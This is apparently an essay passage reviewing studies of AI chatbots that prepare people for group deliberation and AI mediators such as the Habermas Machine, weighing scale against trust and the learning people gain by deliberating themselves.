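Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested AI that prepared people to argue with each other, rather than drafting an agreement for them as a mediator does. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for public health insurance, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

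Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to a chatbot that gave no opinion of its own but asked what they believed, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone, in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone in a discussion group had prepared the same way.

An AI model then scored the quality of each discussion, including how well people justified their views and how they treated counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video ($d$ = 0.31) and those that had reflected alone ($d$ = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

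The same AI model that questioned the participants also scored their discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another model and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement. It would be more convincing if people who did not know which groups had used the chatbot scored whole discussions.

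Reflecting alone made people's views slightly more extreme than watching the video did. This fits Mercier and Sperber's argument that people who reason without an opponent mostly find support for what they already think. The chatbot seems to have partly filled the role of an opponent. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for the other side and a better understanding of its reasons than people who had reflected alone.

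Most of the differences in attitude had faded by the end of the discussion, perhaps because talking to real opponents had a similar effect on everyone. The gap in opinion between the two most distant members of each group also shrank, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.45 after solitary reflection and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues read this as a sign that the chatbot helped people build consensus, but they report only that the gap shrank within each condition, not that it shrank significantly more with the chatbot.

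Unlike the mediator, this chatbot left participants to argue and settle matters themselves. It resembles the tutors that give hints instead of answers and has the same practical drawback, since people who open an ordinary chatbot before a difficult conversation are more likely to ask it for arguments than to ask it to question their own.

### Whether people need to work out an agreement themselves

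People who reach an agreement by arguing with each other may also learn why the others object, come to trust them, and feel bound by terms they helped to work out. In the Habermas Machine experiment, participants never spoke to each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that such a process gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, and that even a widely supported policy may fail in practice if the parties don't trust each other.

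Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, also think that much of the value of deliberation depends on human engagement, so they want AI to support discussion rather than make decisions. But they stress that few people get to take part. A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members, and deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue with briefing materials and trained facilitators, rarely have more than a few hundred. Tessler and colleagues give the example of the American rules for allocating donor kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates improved the rules through public consultation, but the process took 20 years.

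For most citizens, the alternative to AI mediation is an opinion poll or nothing, rather than a long discussion with their neighbours. Compared with that, they learn more as citizens by writing an opinion, then reading and criticising a statement that takes account of other people's views. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiment often said they had learned about other people's views, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to change their own. This argument for AI mediation is much weaker for a family, a school board or two neighbours, because they could have talked to each other and the mediator may replace that conversation.

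Involving more people also creates new problems. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further steps. Residents could check the statement at each step. But if 100 residents share an objection, each at a different table, and every table's statement leaves out its one dissenter's view, the objection will be lost before the first merger, even though a tenth of the residents hold it. The system gave minorities generous weight in groups of five, but nobody has shown that it would do so in this larger process.

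There is hardly any evidence on whether AI-mediated agreements last. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people need personal contact to accept and carry out an agreement in the long run. In a related 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. AI can therefore change minds for months, but keeping an agreement, unlike continuing to doubt a conspiracy theory, may require people to give up their time.

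Shared houses would be a good place to test this. Researchers could randomly assign housemates to agree on a cleaning rota through an AI mediator, through a human mediator or by talking it over themselves. Three months later, they would count how many were still doing their share and ask each person why the others had wanted a different rota. If housemates who used the AI mediator kept to their rotas just as well but understood each other less, people could compromise without much of the learning that critics want to protect. The researchers would then need to see how well the remaining housemates negotiated a new rota without the mediator after someone moved out.
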